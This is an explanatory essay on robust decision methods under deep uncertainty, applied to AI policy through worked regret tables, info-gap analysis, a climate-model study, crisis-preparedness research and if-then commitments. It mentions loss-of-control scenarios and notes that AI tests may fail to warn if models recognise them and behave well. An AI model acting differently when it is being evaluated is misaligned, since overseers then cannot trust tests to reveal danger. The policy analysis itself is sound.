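Decision rules such as maximin start from a fixed list of policies and an agreed account of what each one would do. In AI policy, people also dispute what the policies would do, such as whether a halt would stop dangerous development or just move it abroad. RAND, a US research organisation, calls this "deep uncertainty", meaning that people do not know or cannot agree on how actions lead to consequences, or how likely those consequences are.

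RAND researchers developed a method called Robust Decision Making for such cases, and now use it in planning for water supplies, energy and coastal flooding. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes proposed that planners ask which actions today would serve our long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. Analysts who use the method start with the policies rather than an agreed forecast, and look for the futures in which each policy fails.

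### The steps of Robust Decision Making

1. The people involved in the decision list the possible policies, the uncertainties, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures of success.
2. Analysts run every policy through many combinations of the uncertain values, often thousands.
3. They search the results for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.
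5. They choose signposts, which are events that would show that a failure is becoming likely, and plan a response to each.

The earlier example of four policies shows how this works on a small scale. In this version, the AI risk is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and the halt removes 60% of the risk if rival countries stop too, but only 20% if they continue, which makes six futures. The table gives each policy's regret, and a policy succeeds if its regret is at most 50 units.

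| Future | No action | Testing | Licensing | Long halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 0.1%, rivals stop | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 94.5 |
| Risk 0.1%, rivals continue | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 98.5 |
| Risk 1%, rivals stop | 20 | 10.5 | 0 | 60 |
| Risk 1%, rivals continue | 20 | 10.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Risk 5%, rivals stop | 200 | 150.5 | 60 | 0 |
| Risk 5%, rivals continue | 140 | 90.5 | 0 | 140 |

Licensing succeeds in five of the six futures and the halt in one. Licensing fails only if the risk is high and rivals would stop, so a revised policy could introduce licensing now and prepare a halt that begins if both conditions appear. Suppose the preparation costs 2 units, and a halt that starts later costs 105 units in all and removes 55% of the risk. The revised policy then has a regret of 30 units in the future where licensing failed and at most 9.5 in the others, so it succeeds in all six. The signposts for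 starting the halt might be tests that reveal dangerous abilities and a verified agreement among rivals to stop.

This approach often uses policies that change with circumstances. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that emissions fall but keeps the cuts from becoming too expensive.

Minimax regret would also choose licensing from the original four policies, but it only selects a policy. In Robust Decision Making, analysts use the same regret figures to find when licensing falls short and how to improve it. People can also judge the results by different rules. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that when the future is this uncertain, methods based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

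### How wrong can an estimate be?

Info-gap analysis, the subject of a 2006 book by Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate could be before a policy fails to meet a stated requirement. The policy that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. The table applies this method to the four policies, assuming again that the halt removes 60% of the risk.

| Policy | Highest risk that keeps expected loss within 150 units | Highest risk that keeps it within 300 units |
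|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.5% | 3% |
| Testing | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Licensing | 2% | 4.1% |
| Long halt | 1.25% | 5% |

If the best estimate of the risk is 1% and the government will accept an expected loss of 150 units, licensing is the most robust policy, because it would keep the expected loss within that limit even if the true risk were twice the estimate. If the government will accept 300 units, the halt is the most robust, because it would stay within the limit even if the risk were five times the estimate. The choice of policy therefore depends on how much expected loss the government will accept, which the analysis does not determine.

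The analysis also needs an initial point estimate, and if that estimate is 3%, every policy already fails the stricter requirement. The analysis is equivalent to a break-even calculation when only one quantity is uncertain. When several are, analysts must also decide how to compare errors, such as whether doubling the risk estimate is a bigger mistake than halving the estimated effectiveness of a halt.

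### A hundred models of climate policy

Economists use climate-economy models to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, but the models disagree. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) built 100 models by combining published parts: five projections of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five accounts of the damage. They calculated the best path of carbon dioxide cuts for each model, tested all 100 paths in all 100 models, and chose the path whose largest regret was smallest.

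That path reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, while about 80% of the candidates take longer. Its peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 combinations, peak warming averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C.

The chosen path is strict because emitting too much is a worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount caused four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret was about 15 times as high. The worst cases came from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, so the losses build up over time. This finding also suggests studying damage and future growth next, since better evidence about them would do most to change the result.

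Rennels and colleagues also calculated the policy that gives the best average result if all 100 models are equally likely. That policy ends net emissions nearly 30 years later. But when they ranked the candidate paths by average regret instead of largest regret, they again got a path that reaches zero in 2050. They concluded that their findings were not very sensitive to how they measured regret.

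This is weaker support than it seems. A path's average regret is the average of the best achievable results, which is the same for every path, minus the path's own average result. The path with the lowest average regret is therefore the one with the best average result, which is what the equal-weights policy was designed to achieve. Average regret favours 2050 over the later date only because the equal-weights policy was not among the 100 candidates. The case for 2050 therefore depends on wanting to avoid the largest regrets.

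The study also leaves out the last two steps of Robust Decision Making. Its paths are fixed in advance, so governments in the model never learn or change course.

### What researchers have done for AI

Researchers have recommended these methods for AI but rarely used them. Mengesha, for example, recommended Robust Decision Making in a paper on coordination between AI companies' safety policies, but ran no model. He argued that companies plan to prevent disasters but not to respond together if prevention fails. He proposed a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their planned responses to different scenarios, including what would trigger them. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act.

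Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) went further in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, though they used ratings rather than a simulation. They collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They then rated how useful 13 of 65 government capabilities, such as shutting down a deployed model, would be in each scenario, and compared the rankings under five decision rules.

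Most of the rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this result holds up, a government could start preparing before it has settled its attitude to risk. But under four of the five rules, a capability passes with a middling score for effectiveness or better, so some agreement was likely from the start. The fifth rule requires the top score, which mobilising institutions achieved in only 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed model achieved in 32%. Mengesha and colleagues describe their ranking as preliminary.

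Jackson and colleagues also ran no model in their paper on open problems in risk modelling, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. They pointed out that two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. A government choosing between safeguards might need only the order. They also suggested averaging several models, as weather forecasters do, and giving more weight to models with a record of good predictions, but models of AI catastrophe have no such record.

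*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance but only recommends it. Two articles on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, online forums where people often discuss AI risk, also only recommend it. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* introduces the methods, and *Rebooting AI Governance* sketches a model in which simulated developers, regulators and members of the public each follow their own rules. The second article calls its sketch "very rough and preliminary" and reports no results.

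*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a simulation comparing rules for how much authority an organisation should give an AI system as the system's reliability changes. But the simulation relies on probabilities that the organisation updates as evidence arrives, and it does not concern public policy. None of these works tests whether licensing or a halt would succeed across many futures.

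### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. In the example of four policies, testing costs 0.5 units, so it meets their standard if its other benefits, such as finding ordinary security flaws, are worth at least that much. Licensing would need other benefits worth 10 units, and a halt would need 100.

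Their standard is useful for choosing first steps but too strict as a limit on everything a government may do. Fire insurance would fail that standard, since it wastes money if there is no chance of a fire.

The reader who wanted policies checked against a high risk too had another objection. They doubted that anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk. Both points are fair. At a risk of 5%, testing is better than doing nothing, but it leaves an expected loss of about 450 units, compared with 300 for a halt that rivals joined.

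Other policies help at one end of the range and do harm at the other. Suppose letting anyone download a powerful model brings 5 units of benefit and raises AI risk by a tenth of its original level. If the original risk is 0.01%, the release adds 0.1 units of expected loss and is clearly worthwhile. If the original risk is 5%, it adds 50 units, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A policy can pass both checks without being the best choice at both ends of the risk range. For example, testing rules can also give officials the data and legal powers they would need for licensing. Such rules cost little if the risk is negligible, and they let officials introduce stricter measures more quickly if it is high.

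### If-then commitments and late warnings

An if-then commitment states in advance what a company or government will do if a specified danger sign appears. For example, a developer might promise to withdraw a model if tests show that it can help novices make biological weapons. As Mengesha and colleagues note, this settles who will act and how, without anyone needing to predict when. Such commitments can also appeal to people who disagree about the risk, because a sceptic who doubts the danger sign will ever appear expects the promise to be almost no burden. AI companies' safety frameworks already include some if-then commitments.

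A promise to halt later works only if the warning comes early enough. If thieves copy a database, a late response can still limit the damage, but no response can reverse human extinction. Sunstein advised regulators to pay to keep their options open when harm is irreversible, but the option to halt later is worth little if the warning comes too late.

Suppose the AI risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and rivals would join a halt. An immediate halt has an expected loss of 140 units in the first case and 460 in the second, or 300 on average. Licensing has 80 and 640, or 360 on average. A government could instead start with licensing and promise to switch to a halt if a danger sign appears. Let d be the probability that the sign appears in time if the risk is 9%. If switching costs nothing extra and there are no false alarms, the expected loss is:

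360 − 90 × d

With a perfect warning, this is 270 units, better than either fixed policy. But the commitment is better than an immediate halt only if d is above two-thirds, or above three-quarters if the sign also appears falsely in a quarter of cases where the risk is 1%.

The value of keeping the option open is how much it improves on the best fixed policy. If the warning works nine times in ten and never gives a false alarm, that value is 21 units, so the government should pay at most that much for the tests, legal powers and trained staff the promise requires. If the warning works only six times in ten, the option is worth nothing, and the government should halt immediately.

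An accurate warning can still come too late. If officials need a year to build the means to enforce a halt, a test that gives three months' notice does not help. In the crisis-preparedness exercise, all but one of the 13 capabilities generally required preparation before the crisis, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once. AI tests may also give no warning if models recognise them and behave well.

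One remedy is to set the trigger well before the point of danger, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. Earlier triggers cause more false alarms, which Mengesha warns can weaken trust and create pressure to relax standards. But in the example, a false alarm causes a loss of 60 units and a missed warning a loss of 180, so preventing one missed warning justifies up to three false alarms.

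### How the choice of futures affects the result

Analysts who test a policy across many possible futures have to choose which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. These methods therefore don't avoid probabilities entirely, though their supporters sometimes suggest that they make probabilities unnecessary. *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty* argues that expected-utility reasoning is "virtually useless" when nobody knows the probabilities.

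The choice of futures matters most when analysts count how often each policy succeeds. Suppose an analyst assumes that rivals would join a halt and tests risks of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Licensing succeeds in two of the three futures and the halt in one. If the analyst adds risks of 7% and 9%, the halt succeeds in three of five and licensing in two. The result reverses without any new evidence about AI. Counting gives every future the same weight, so including more futures of one kind gives that kind more influence.

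Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that "library composition becomes the implicit weighting". They point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US government planning exercise involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards that threat. To reduce this bias, they chose several dimensions in advance, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. This makes their choices visible but doesn't eliminate them. For example, when several scenarios fitted the same combination, they picked the most severe one.

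Methods based on the largest regret don't depend on how many similar futures are included, but a single extreme future can decide the result. The climate study used five accounts of the damage from warming, whereas its two cost versions came from the same model and differed mainly in when removing carbon from the air becomes feasible. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their analysis of costs. A slower path might have done better under a model in which rapid emissions cuts were far more expensive.

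The criticism is weakest against the search for conditions in which a policy fails. In the example, licensing fails only if the risk is high and rivals would stop, and adding more high-risk futures does not change that. (Analysts who overlook an important uncertainty could still miss another way for it to fail.)

Once analysts have found such a condition, they can ask how likely it is. Preparing for a later halt makes licensing 2 units worse in five of the six futures and 30 units better in the sixth, so preparing is worthwhile if the sixth future has a probability above 2/32, or about 6%. The government can therefore justify the preparation with a lower bound above that threshold, without estimating the probability of each of the other five futures.
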